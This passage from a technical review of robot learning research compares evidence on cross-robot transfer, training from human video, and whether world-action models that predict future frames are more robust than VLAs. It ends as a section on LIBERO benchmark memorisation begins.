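Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say for certain which tasks are new, and argue that generalisation consists of recombining familiar pieces. That is reasonable if the goal is a useful robot, but predicting whether the robot will cope with the next appliance requires knowing how similar the closest training example was.

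It is easier to check whether a robot is new to a model than whether a task is. Researchers can see whether a dataset includes a YAM arm, but a clip labelled "tidy the kitchen" could show almost any movement. Zha and colleagues list all 16 datasets they used, so others can check their claim.

### Google's robots

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports tests like the shirt-folding one on three robots: the two-armed ALOHA, a pair of Franka arms and the Apollo humanoid. The model had trained on data from all three, but each robot attempted tasks that appeared only in another robot's data. Models trained on data from a single robot did poorly.

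Pooling data helped Apollo most, since it had the least data of its own, and helped ALOHA less, since it already had a lot. Google DeepMind then added a training method called motion transfer, meant to align the movements of different robots. This further improved results on ALOHA and the Franka arms but had a smaller effect on Apollo. The developers suggest that alignment may work less well when robots' bodies differ greatly, which would limit the benefit of pooling.

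In July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, which can control a humanoid's whole body. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes an Apollo 2 robot that walks to a table, picks up a watering can and puts it on a shelf. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* and eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* give success rates from the company's charts.

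| Robot | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2 with Inspire hands | Pick up an object from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Pick up an object from a table | 68.4% |
| | Pick up an object from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2 with SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tie a trash bag | 44% |
| | Close a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo with two-fingered grippers | Insert an object precisely | 89.6% |
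| | Pick and place objects | 74.2% |

One set of weights controls all three robots, but it performs better with some than others. The simple grippers did better than the five-fingered SharpaWave hands on most tasks, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that using many fingers is still difficult. However, the robots attempted different tasks, so the table can't separate the effect of the body from the difficulty of the task. The same hand succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, so success also depends heavily on the movement.

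*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the next version in November. In a trial at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, Apollo 2 humanoids picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into containers in the order the production line needed. Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands, while a second model kept track of the work. The robots succeeded 96% of the time, but according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the company did not disclose the number of attempts, the duration or the pace of the line. The margin of error would be about 8 points with 25 attempts and less than 1 point with 2,500. The trial is encouraging evidence of reliability on a working production line, but it doesn't test transfer to a new body because the previous version already controlled Apollo 2.

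### Adapting to a new robot with a few demonstrations

If a model doesn't work zero-shot on a new robot, developers can train it further on that robot. Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, a smaller model that runs on the robot itself, typically needs fewer than 200 examples to adapt to a new two-armed robot, according to Parada.

In Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), success rose with the hours of data per task, from 6.7% to 53.3% on the SO101 robot and from 24.4% to 75.6% on the Dexmate. The previous version reached only 6.7% on the SO101 and 33.3% on the Dexmate. Better pretraining may explain much of the improvement between versions, although they may also differ in other ways. Google DeepMind warns that the model is still limited on tasks unlike its training data and on robots with many joints.

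LAP's word descriptions also made adaptation faster. After 20 demonstrations of hanging a roll of tape on a rack, the YAM arm made about 50% progress on the task. The other versions needed roughly 2.5 times as many demonstrations to do as well.

Collecting a few hours of demonstrations is little work for a factory that will use the same robot for years. But fast adaptation doesn't show whether skills are independent of the body. A model might adapt quickly because it already has a general grasping skill, or because it recognises objects well and only has to learn the movements.

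### A test that would settle the question

LAP comes closest to a direct test, but Zha and colleagues varied how the model described actions rather than how many bodies it learned from. A decisive experiment would vary the number of bodies and keep the amount of data fixed. One model could train on 10,000 hours from two kinds of robot, and another on 10,000 hours from twenty, with the same tasks and scenes. Both would then attempt those tasks, without demonstrations, on robots that neither had trained on. The test robots should range from a familiar arm with a new gripper to a two-armed robot with five-fingered hands. A third model, trained on the test robots, would show how high a score to expect. With 200 attempts per robot, the margin of error on each success rate would be about 7 percentage points.

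A model trained on twenty bodies is more likely than one trained on fewer to have a body much like the test robot in its training data, and it could succeed by controlling the new robot as if it were the old one. For a fair comparison, the researchers would need to choose test robots that are equally close to the most similar body in each model's training data.

If pooling data produces skills that don't depend on the body, the model trained on twenty bodies should do clearly better and score close to the third model, even on the five-fingered hands. If the skills are tied to the bodies in the data, the first two models should score about the same, and both should get worse as the test robots become less familiar.

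## Does human video teach robots?

The human body appears in more recordings than any other, and many developers now treat people as one more kind of robot in the training data. A head-mounted camera costs far less than a robot with an operator, and a person can wear it in any kitchen or workshop. Such video has already improved ZimaBlue and SALA, but it isn't clear whether it teaches robots new movements or only introduces new objects and rooms. It's also unclear whether it can replace robot data or only add to it.

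### From a head camera to gripper movements

Behaviour cloning needs recorded actions, and a video has none. Latent actions are one way round this. The studies in this section mostly estimate the person's actual movements instead:

1. A person wears a camera on the head while doing a task. Some also wear small cameras on the wrists, where many robots have them.
2. Software works out how the head camera moved by tracking fixed features of the room, a method called SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping).
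3. A hand-tracking program estimates the 3D positions of about 20 points on each hand.
4. Software combines the two results to place the hand in the room, and treats the pose of the palm or wrist as if it were the pose of a robot's gripper.

Step 2 matters because the camera moves with the head. If a hand rests 50 centimetres from the camera and the head turns by 10 degrees, the hand seems to move by almost 9 centimetres. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EgoStudy*, remove this effect by computing

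Δp(t) = Rᵀ (p(t) − p(0))

where p is the wrist's position in the room and R is the camera's orientation at the start of the action chunk. A reach of 10 centimetres straight ahead then gives the same numbers in every room, for a person or a robot.

Hand movements are harder to map to a gripper because a hand has no single measure of how far it is open. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, take no gripper signal from people, so their model learns when to open and close the gripper from robot data alone. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *EWAM*, infer the moment of grasping from the gap between the fingers and the object. They place the gripper's tip midway between the thumb and index finger, then search for arm movements that follow that point. In the worst of five recordings, the resulting robot movement was at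 least 77 millimetres from its target in 5% of time steps, enough to miss a cup. That figure doesn't include errors in tracking the person's hand.

For robots with fingers, *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) converts 21 points on the human hand into joint angles for a 22-joint robot hand. A robot trained on wrist movement alone often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. None of these methods recovers how hard the person pressed, which touch researchers say is the missing information.

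### Fourteen hours of video and four tests

Kareer and colleagues, most of them at Physical Intelligence, added human video to π0.5's training data. People recorded 14 hours in total, repeating each task as a robot operator would and keeping their hands in view. Each training mix was half human video of the new situation and half robot data from the most similar task. The model learned from both by predicting actions and writing the next subtask. The researchers added no loss to make human and robot data look alike.

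| Test | What only the human video contained | Score without human video | Score with human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill a spice rack | The test kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidy a dresser | The test bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clear a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Put eggs in cartons | Sorting the eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two scores are success rates, and the others measure how many objects the robot placed correctly. With 20 to 40 trials per test, the gain on the spice rack is too large to be chance. The gain on the dresser is less certain, at 1.7 standard errors if each model had 20 trials and 2.4 if each had 40.

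The egg test is the most informative. Without human video, the robot could pick up eggs and put them in cartons, but it ignored their colour. It learned to sort them by colour from the human video. However, it already knew the movements, and the same is largely true of the other three tests. The results are good evidence that human video can teach a robot what to do with which object, but weak evidence that it can teach a new physical skill.

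The benefit of human video depended on the model's earlier robot training. Kareer and colleagues repeated the tests with six starting models, ranging from a VLM with no robot training to one trained on the full π0.5 mixture. Human video didn't help when the model had seen none or a quarter of the available combinations of scene and task. On the dresser, it didn't help when the model had seen half of them either, and may have done harm. The gains became large at three-quarters and above, and data from other kinds of robot increased them further.

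On the egg test, more pretraining hardly helped the model without human video, but the model with human video kept improving. Pretraining had evidently made the model better at learning from people, as well as better in general. The larger fractions had both more data and more variety, though, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

The researchers also compared human video with a similar amount of data from the target robot. The two were almost equally useful on the egg and dresser tasks, but robot data was clearly better for clearing a table. On that task, human video and 400 demonstrations from a different robot arm both helped, but neither matched the target robot's data. This supports the idea that a model treats a person much like another robot body.

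### Why overlapping embeddings are weak evidence

To explain the effect of pretraining, Kareer and colleagues compared the model's embeddings of human and robot data. They averaged the VLM's output vectors for each example and plotted the averages with t-SNE, a method for showing long vectors in two dimensions that is designed to keep near neighbours together. With no robot pretraining, human and robot examples formed separate clusters. As pretraining became more varied, the clusters overlapped more and transfer also improved.

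A t-SNE plot is a poor measure of overlap. The method distorts larger distances, and its output changes with its settings, so groups of points that overlap in the plot may be separate in the original space. The researchers judged the overlap by eye.

Even a perfect measure of overlap would not show that overlap improves transfer. Varied pretraining changes a model in many ways, and the overlap could be a side effect of whichever change improved the scores. The plots also come from models that had already trained on the human and robot data together, so the overlap may result from successful learning rather than cause it. A causal test would keep the pretraining fixed, change only the overlap, for instance with an extra loss that pushes the clouds apart, and check whether transfer gets worse.

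Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos*, tested whether their video model represents movement similarly across different bodies before any robot training. The model sees one person doing a task and predicts the actions and future frames of another person doing the same task elsewhere. They fitted a formula to predict movement from the model's features for two bodies, then applied it to a third. On robot recordings, its predictions correlated with the real movement at 0.28, compared with 0.25 after ordinary training on single human videos and 0.03 for the original video model. The features therefore share only limited information about movement across bodies, and pairing the videos added little to it.

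After robot training, the model pretrained on paired videos succeeded in 68.3% of attempts on the MimicDroid benchmark, compared with 40.9% for the original video model. Alignment and success rose together, but pretraining on human videos also changed the model in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that better alignment caused the gain.

### EgoScale's law for 20,000 hours

Zheng and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, used over a thousand times as much video as Kareer and colleagues. Their 20,854 hours show people working in homes, shops, repair workshops and factories. They trained a VLA on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours, and measured how well it predicted hand movements in human videos it had not seen. The error followed

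L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D

almost exactly (R² = 0.9983). The paper defines D as the number of hours, but the error would then be negative beyond about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours. The error is then 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,000, and each doubling of the data lowers it by about 0.002. Even on this reading, the line reaches zero near three million hours, so it must flatten before then.

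The law describes predictions about people, and a model could improve at those without getting better at controlling a robot. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained each model further on robot demonstrations of five tasks, including separating one card from a deck and transferring liquid with a syringe. Average task completion rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000. Because these tasks depend on the fingers, the result is the best evidence so far that human video can help with dexterity.

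The models still needed a small amount of robot data. In another test, a model went through an intermediate training stage with 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data from matching scenes. It then received one robot demonstration for each task or type of bottle, plus 100 by people, and reached 88% on folding a shirt and 55% on unscrewing bottles. Models that skipped either the intermediate stage or the large-scale human pretraining failed.

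### Holding the robot data fixed

EgoStudy (November 2026) isolates the effect of human video more carefully. Yuan and colleagues trained a VLA and a WAM on between 1% and 100% of about 1,850 hours of human data. They kept the robot data, the number of training steps and the share of training examples that came from robots fixed, and measured errors on robot recordings instead of human ones.

| Change from 1% to 100% of the human data | VLA | WAM |
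|---|---|---|
| Wrist-translation error, real robot | −20.2% | −18.8% |
| Wrist-translation error, simulated robot | −14.6% | −9.6% |
| Wrist-rotation and fingertip error | No consistent decline | No consistent decline |
| Success in simulation | 38.3% to 43.8% | 39.6% to 45.4% |

The success rates come from 240 trials per model, ten on each of 24 tasks. The standard error of the VLA's gain is

√(0.383 × 0.617 / 240 + 0.438 × 0.562 / 240) ≈ 0.045

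or 4.5 percentage points. The gain of 5.5 points is 1.2 standard errors, and the WAM's 5.8 points is 1.3. Both are well within the 95% margin of about 9 points, so neither exceeds sampling error. Averaging the two gives a gain of 5.6 points with a margin of 6.2, which is suggestive but still not conclusive. It would take about 1,250 trials per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of this size.

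The improvement in wrist translation is more convincing, because it appears in both models and on both robots. Human video seems to help a robot learn where to move its hand more than how to turn it or place its fingers. Yuan and colleagues suggest two reasons. Hand tracking may be too inaccurate to capture small finger movements, and human and robot fingers may need different movements to hold the same object.

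EgoStudy's result seems to conflict with EgoScale's results on card sorting and syringes. But EgoScale had 11 times as much human video, and it trained on joint angles, whereas EgoStudy trained on fingertip poses. When Zheng and colleagues tried fingertip poses in EgoScale, the grasps were unstable, because small errors in a fingertip's position could produce implausible joint angles. EgoStudy's result may therefore reflect its use of fingertip poses as much as the value of human video.

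In EgoStudy, Yuan and colleagues also measured the separation between human and robot embeddings, dividing the distance between the two groups' averages by the spread within each group. With more human video, this ratio fell for the VLA but did not fall consistently for the WAM. Yet the WAM's wrist error on the real robot fell almost as much as the VLA's. At least for this kind of model and this measure, human video can help without bringing human and robot embeddings closer together.

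### Swapping robot episodes for human ones

Wang and colleagues tested replacement directly on a humanoid that had to pour from one cup into another. Each model had ten trials.

| Task data | Earlier pretraining | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| 90 robot episodes | Robot data | 7/10 |
| 60 robot and 30 human episodes | Robot data | 4/10 |
| 60 robot and 30 human episodes | Human video | 6/10 |

Replacing a third of the robot episodes cut success from 70% to 40%, or to 60% with human pretraining. Ten trials are too few to establish either difference. If the models that scored 70% and 40% both had a true success rate of about 55%, they would differ by at least three successes in about 26% of such tests. The three models' errors on 30 recorded robot episodes were 0.0098, 0.0231 and 0.0164 respectively, which ranks them in the same order and makes it more likely that the drop in success is real.

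*Adding* human episodes, by contrast, improved performance. When the researchers changed the cups and tablecloth, a robot trained on 60 robot episodes without pretraining succeeded in one of ten trials. Adding 1,000 human episodes raised that to six. Adding only 30 human episodes raised it to two, as did adding 30 robot episodes.

*Ego4WAM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with a two-armed robot. Its success at putting unfamiliar objects into a basket rose from 10% to 60% after people demonstrated the task with those objects. In unfamiliar scenes, success rose only from 0% to 20%. For folding cloth, 500 human demonstrations largely made up for cutting the number of robot demonstrations from 300 to 100, but not for cutting it to 20.

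Broader training changed that last result. After training on many human tasks and about 90 hours of data from robots doing other things, the model reached 80% success with 20 robot demonstrations and the same 500 human ones. Like Kareer and colleagues, Sun and colleagues found that a model learns more from a few targeted human demonstrations after broad training. On the simulated RoboDojo benchmark, though, adding rarer human tasks raised scores on long tasks but lowered them on tasks that need precision.

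Human video may be more valuable in pretraining than in the final stage of training. According to *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), *HumanScale* (2026) reports that pretraining on human video can outperform pretraining on the same number of hours of robot data. That comparison used prediction error after robot training, whereas Wang and colleagues measured success on a simulated robot that was absent from the training data. Pretraining on about 2,084 hours of human video raised the best success rate from 40.1% to 66.9% across 50 tasks. The baseline had no such pretraining, so the gain doesn't show that human video is better than robot data.

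### What DYNA-2 and GEN-1.5 add

The largest claims come from companies that sell robots or robot models. In an August 2026 press release, Dyna Robotics (2026) announced DYNA-2, a WAM pretrained on more than a million hours of first-person human video and no robot data. The company says performance improves smoothly and predictably with more human video and has not plateaued. It also says pretraining alone raised success in high-precision manufacturing from 20% to 80–90%.

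The newsletter topicqueue, in *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, examined the company's technical report and found that the manufacturing figure comes from a single task. Across 14 tasks, after further training on robot data, the average score was 20% with 1,000 hours of human video, 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million. Each tenfold increase in video raised the average, but unevenly, by 8, 17 and then 8 points. Individual tasks can be much less predictable. The score for turning a key in a lockbox stayed at 0% up to 100,000 hours and then jumped to 90%.

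DYNA-2 did learn from actions, although the press release contrasts video with scarce action data. Its developers estimated the actions from wrist poses and grasps in the videos, much as the other studies do. Dyna Robotics ran and scored the tests itself and has not released the model or the data. Other laboratories could repeat part of the work, because 27 of the 39 tasks in a separate test without robot training come from a public dataset.

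GEN-1.5 is less relevant to learning from ordinary video. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports that the model succeeded in 59% of attempts at ten short tasks after a single demonstration, with no further training. Its success rate rose to 83% after ten training steps on five minutes of data per task. The company describes its pretraining data as "physical interaction data", and people recorded the human demonstrations with a pair of hand-held grippers. Each gripper records how far it is open and has the same shape as the robot's, so nobody has to infer how a human hand corresponds to the robot's gripper.

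Generalist AI also says the robot can sometimes copy a person who demonstrates a task with bare hands, but gives no success rate. The model's prediction error kept falling over eight months of pretraining, but the company changed the architecture and algorithms during that time, so the decline doesn't measure the effect of data alone.

### Measuring an exchange rate

A developer with a fixed budget needs to know how many hours of human video improve a robot as much as one more hour of robot data. None of these studies measures this over a wide range. Researchers could do so by starting with one model and 100 hours of robot data, then giving some versions another 10 or 100 hours of robot data and others 100, 1,000 or 10,000 hours of video of people doing the same tasks. All versions would train for the same number of steps. With about 400 real-robot trials per version, the experiment would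 have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference in success rate between two versions.

The tests should separately measure how well a robot learns three things from human video: new objects or rooms, new rules such as sorting by colour, and finger movements that appear only in the human video. Current evidence suggests that human video will be a good substitute for robot data when teaching objects and rules. For finger movements, it could be such a poor substitute that no practical amount of video is enough.

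A further version could show why by having people wear motion-capture gloves during some of the recordings. Researchers could then train one model on the measured finger movements and another on movements estimated from the same video. If the glove data made the robot clearly more dexterous, better hand tracking would make existing video more useful. If it made no difference, the obstacle would more likely be the difference between human and robot hands, or the missing sense of touch, and more video would help little with either.

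## Does predicting the future make a policy more robust?

Developers disagree about whether a world-action model (WAM) should keep predicting future frames once it controls a robot. DreamZero keeps predicting them, which makes it slow even on data-centre processors. If the benefit of predicting video comes entirely from training, a robot could skip the predictions and react much faster.

### Fast-WAM: predicting only in training

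Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, argue that the robot can skip them. Their model joins Wan2.2, a video generator with five billion parameters, to an action expert with one billion. In training, the network processes the current image, noisy versions of future frames, and noisy actions. It learns by flow matching to remove the noise from both the frames and the actions, and the total loss is

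L = L_action + λ · L_video

where λ sets the weight of video prediction. The attention mask lets the actions attend to the current image but not to the future frames. On the robot, the model can therefore leave out the future frames altogether. The video generator processes the current image once, and the action expert generates the movement from the resulting features.

Yuan and colleagues compared Fast-WAM with three variants in simulation. The table shows percentage success rates.

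| Version | RoboTwin 2.0 | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM: no future frames at run time | 91.8 | 97.6 |
| Joint model: generates frames and actions together | 90.6 | 98.5 |
| Generates frames first, then actions | 91.3 | 98.0 |
| Fast-WAM trained without video prediction | 83.8 | 93.5 |

Removing video prediction from training lowered success rates by 8 percentage points on RoboTwin and 4 on LIBERO. Removing it only at run time made little difference on average, but results on individual tasks varied a lot. For example, Fast-WAM, which skips video prediction at run time, pressed a stapler in 94% of attempts, compared with 51% for the joint model, which predicts video and actions together.

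A towel-folding test on a real robot gave a similar result, with success falling to 10% when training left out video prediction. Fast-WAM took 190 milliseconds per action chunk, compared with 810 for the version that generates frames first. However, the best policy on this task was π0.5, a VLA with extensive robot pretraining.

Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* lists a 96.4% success rate for Fast-WAM over 2,000 LIBERO attempts, close to the original result. But all these tests resemble the training data. Even RoboTwin's randomised scenes do, because the training set included 25,000 demonstrations in such scenes.

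### What happens when conditions change

Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, repeated the comparison under less familiar conditions. They trained Fast-WAM and the joint model with the same video generator, data and number of steps. The two models differed only in whether action tokens could attend to future video tokens.

| Simulated test | Joint model | Fast-WAM |
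|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, familiar conditions | 97.75% | 96.85% |
| LIBERO-Plus: changed cameras, lighting, wording and so on | 67.72% | 53.75% |
| LIBERO with 10 demonstrations per task | 96.95% | 88.50% |
| New tasks, no data | 6.25% | 2.10% |
| New tasks, video without action labels | 69.90% | 5.90% |

For the last two rows, the team withheld one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks at a time and used video of the withheld tasks to train only the video generator. Training on this video raised the joint model's score by 64 points and Fast-WAM's by 4.

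The split between video prediction and inverse dynamics can explain this gap. The joint model's action expert learns which movements lead to a given future, so once the video generator can predict a new task, the action expert can use that prediction. Fast-WAM's action expert never learns to use predicted futures in this way.

Neither design could do much on the new tasks without any data on them. In a wider comparison of six models, including π0.5, none exceeded 15.2% on this test, and all six scored zero on the long tasks. DreamZero made more progress on unseen tasks, but it had trained on much more varied robot data. Predicting the future evidently doesn't give a policy a new skill without video or demonstrations of the task.

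### Why pure noise is enough

The joint model normally removes the noise from its future frames in ten passes. Zhou and colleagues stopped this process early in the trained model, while the action expert continued as usual. When they stopped it after one pass, the action expert could use only features that the video generator had computed from the current image, the instruction and pure noise.

One pass was enough to beat Fast-WAM on LIBERO's spatial tasks, by 26.4 points under changed conditions and by 89.8 points on tasks known only from video. Further passes added at most 1.8 points in any test, and they lowered success by at least 1.6 points under changed conditions.

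Noise contains no information about the future, so the benefit must come from what the network computes at those positions. A likely explanation follows from the training target. When the future frames are pure noise, the output with the lowest average error is

ε − E[y | o, ℓ]

where ε is the noise and y the compressed future frames. E[y | o, ℓ] is the average of all the futures that could follow from the current image o and the instruction ℓ. To produce this output, the network has to work out roughly what will change. Like flow matching's first step in the bottle example, the first pass estimates a blurred average of the possibilities, and the action expert can use the features behind that estimate.

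Extra tokens alone don't help. When Zhou and colleagues trained versions with zeros or learned vectors in place of the noise, success on tasks the model had seen only in video fell from 97.2% to about 10%. They point out that the video generator had learned to process noisy frames in its original training but had never processed these substitutes.

These results show that the robot doesn't need a finished video of what it is about to do. Prediction may still be needed, since the useful features come from a network trained to predict. The term "imagining" the future is misleading if it suggests that the robot uses a picture of it.

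### Simple-WAM

Zhou and colleagues built Simple-WAM on this finding. It keeps the future tokens as pure noise and runs the video generator once per action chunk. In training, half the examples use pure noise for the future frames, so the model is trained more on the only input it will use on the robot. Simple-WAM takes 75 milliseconds per chunk, compared with 62 for Fast-WAM and 287 for the joint model on the same graphics card.

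On LIBERO-Plus, Simple-WAM succeeded in 79.5% of attempts, nearly 12 percentage points more than the joint model. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar camera view or background degrades the frames the joint model generates, and that Simple-WAM avoids this problem because it uses noise in place of generated frames.

All three models were also tested on a real two-armed robot, with 30 attempts at each of four tasks and one new task. Each score is the average percentage of subgoals completed.

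| Real-robot test | Fast-WAM | Joint model | Simple-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 87.6 | 87.0 | 85.3 |
| Changed lighting, layout or background | 25.2 | 68.3 | 69.2 |
| 50 demonstrations per task instead of 200 | 37.2 | 66.7 | 69.6 |
| New task, no data | 0.0 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| New task, video without action labels | 10.0 | 68.9 | 87.8 |

The gaps between Fast-WAM and the other two models are far too large to be chance. But the new task, storing objects in a stated order, seems to combine skills from the training tasks, which included storing blocks and moving objects in order. The result is therefore better evidence that a robot can learn from video how to recombine movements than that it can learn new ones. None of the three models was pretrained on large robot datasets, and such pretraining might narrow the gaps.

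### Which part of the prediction matters

Another controlled study, *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar conclusion. Access to future video tokens raised success on LIBERO-Plus, which tests unfamiliar conditions, by 16.1 points in one pair of models and 14.9 in another. On familiar tasks with a simulated humanoid, it lowered success by 2.3 and 4.0 points. The familiar and unfamiliar tests used different robots and tasks, so the reversal may not be due to familiarity alone.

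Tang and colleagues then altered the predicted frames while the policy was running. Mixing in noise at up to 50% strength hardly changed the robot's actions, but swapping the order of the two predicted frames lowered success by 24 to 32 points under changed conditions. The policies seem to depend much more on the order of the predicted events than on their appearance.

Policies did better on the familiar tasks with video tokenisers that combine several frames into each token, but did better on LIBERO-Plus with tokenisers that process each frame separately, especially when the camera changed or the sensor data was noisy. A policy may come to rely on the motion patterns in the combined tokens, and those patterns become less reliable when conditions change.

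A robot can also use prediction to choose between movements. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a VLA proposes eight movements and a world model selects the one with the best predicted result. This raised success from 65% to 77% on the main tasks, and from 25% to 49% on variants of familiar tasks. With new objects or motions, success stayed near zero because none of the VLA's proposals was good enough.

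### VLAs and WAMs under the same recipe

These experiments compare WAMs with each other. *VLANeXt Family* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compares them with VLAs, training both with the same recipe and no robot pretraining. On LIBERO, the VLA scored 97.4% with a two-billion-parameter VLM and 98.4% with four billion parameters. The WAM, built on the same video generator as Fast-WAM, scored 98.2%, which fell to 95.6% without video prediction in training. A Fast-WAM-style mask did slightly better than joint generation (98.2% versus 97.6%).

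This supports Yuan and colleagues' view, again only under familiar conditions, because Wu and colleagues tested their WAM only on standard LIBERO. They did test the VLA on LIBERO-Plus, where it averaged 83.9%, more than Simple-WAM. This shows that a policy can be fairly robust without a video generator, but not that VLAs are more robust than WAMs, because the training recipes differ.

Other design choices mattered at least as much as prediction. On LIBERO-Plus's spatial tasks, adding a wrist camera raised an early version of the VLA from 56.2% to 80.5%. Training a later version to predict a future image raised it from 87.7% to 90.3%, but nearly tripled the computation needed for training. A loss that compares the frequencies in predicted and recorded movements raised the same version to 93.1% with almost no extra computation.

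Robot pretraining can also make a VLA robust. *Faster-WAM* (2026) lists LIBERO-Plus scores of 85.7% for the VLA π0.5 and 69.5% for LingBot-VA, a WAM with robot pretraining. Zhou and colleagues give similar averages, but the two papers assign LingBot-VA's individual scores to different kinds of change, so that breakdown is unreliable.

A WAM's clearest advantage is that it can learn a task from video without action labels. A standard VLA can't use such video, although one trained with latent actions could. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) also found that, in simulation, WAMs often moved the target object closer to its goal and disturbed other objects less. The study compared existing models, so differences in their training data could explain this result.

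### An independent ranking on real robots

*RoboArena* ranks policies through double-blind comparisons on real robots. Evaluators at seven universities chose their own tasks and ran two policies on each without knowing which was which. The first ranking used more than 600 comparisons.

The review *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* found that by mid-2026, WAMs such as DreamZero were near the top of the rankings, alongside a VLA called Spirit. It found no clear winner, and noted that π0.5 remained competitive with newer models. Some of the rankings relied on few tests, and some volunteer evaluation teams often did not complete their assigned comparisons. The policies also differ in size and training data, so their ranks can't isolate the effect of predicting the future.

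Simulation isn't yet a good substitute for these tests. Nvidia says the ranking in its simulated benchmark correlates strongly with RoboArena's. *AnyRank* (2026) found that tests in a video world model correlated well with real performance when the comparison included one very weak policy, but were a poor guide to how the other policies ranked. Nvidia's benchmark also includes very weak policies, so the correlation may be strong even if the benchmark ranks the best policies poorly.

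### Distilling a video model into a small policy

Some researchers try to keep the benefits of a video model without running it on the robot. In distillation, a small "student" policy learns to reproduce a large "teacher" model's internal features, and only the student controls the robot.

Dao, Yamsani and colleagues (2026), in *Think Like a World Model, Act Like a VLA*, add one term to a VLA's training loss:

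1 − cos(p(f_S), f_T)

Here f_S and f_T are the student's and teacher's average image features for one camera, p is a small network that gives them the same length, and cos is cosine similarity. The team computes the teacher's features once, before training, and discards p afterwards. The student has 0.8 billion parameters and takes 32 milliseconds per decision. Distillation raised its LIBERO score from 95.3% to 97.9%. On a simulated humanoid, the score rose from 48.2% to 50.5%, a gain about as large as the variation between repeated tests.

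The main teacher was the part of Nvidia's Cosmos 3 that interprets images, not the part that generates video, so the gain may come as much from a larger model's visual knowledge as from learning to predict. Dao and colleagues report that other teachers, including Fast-WAM, also helped.

*W2A* (Zhang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) trains an action model to match compressed features from a video generator, taken partway through the generator's noise removal. The action model scored 95.9% on LIBERO and ran about 21 times as fast as a typical WAM. On a real robot, it inserted a USB plug in 50% of attempts, compared with 20% for OpenVLA, a much older model.

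Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that these students could lose robustness because they don't predict the future while acting. The evidence so far is limited, and Dao and colleagues' simulated tests used familiar conditions. *W2A* tests a policy in a simulated environment after training it in three others. In the new environment, the policy completed an average of 4.30 of five consecutive tasks, almost the same as Video Prediction Policy (4.33), which keeps its video model at run time. Distillation may therefore preserve some robustness, but the two policies differ in other ways.

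### A real-robot comparison that would settle the matter

Tests on real robots support Zhou and colleagues' main finding, but the experiments that explain it lack such support. Zhou's team used only one group of simulated LIBERO tasks to test the effect of stopping after one pass. Tang and colleagues used real recordings only to compare predicted actions with recorded ones, and VLANeXt compared VLAs and WAMs only in simulation.

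A decisive test would train four policies of similar size on the same robot data: a VLA, Fast-WAM, Simple-WAM and the joint model. The VLA should learn latent actions from any unlabelled video the others receive. Each policy would need one version with large-scale robot pretraining and one without. The robots should keep moving while the models compute, so that delays from slow predictions affect the results.

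*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a suitable test system, with 18 real tasks on three kinds of robot and standard lighting, layouts and reset procedures. Researchers could use it to test the policies under familiar conditions, then change the camera position, lighting and objects one at a time, and finally add tasks that appear only in video. About 400 attempts for each policy in each condition should be enough to detect a 10-point difference.

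If video prediction helps only as a training signal, Fast-WAM should match Simple-WAM and the joint model in every condition, and all three should beat the VLA. If prediction must continue while the robot acts, Fast-WAM should fall behind the other two WAMs when conditions change. If the gaps disappear with robot pretraining, prediction is mainly a substitute for robot data, and developers could choose between them on cost.

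## Do high test scores reflect understanding or memorised scenes?

LIBERO is the benchmark developers use most often to compare robot policies. Its four suites test spatial reasoning, telling objects apart, choosing between goals and carrying out long sequences of actions, according to *ReViP* (2026). A person would need those abilities to do the tasks, but a model may rely on them less because it has trained on the same tasks.

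Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test and the training data share the same instruction, surroundings, objects and condition for success. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice. A policy that recognised the scene and replayed a stored movement with minor corrections would score well.

LIBERO scores also no longer distinguish good models from one another. *ΔWAM* (2026) presents a world-action model that scores 98.2% without large-scale robot pretraining, and lists 98.6% as the best reported result. The difference is well within the margin of error.

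### Changing one thing at a time

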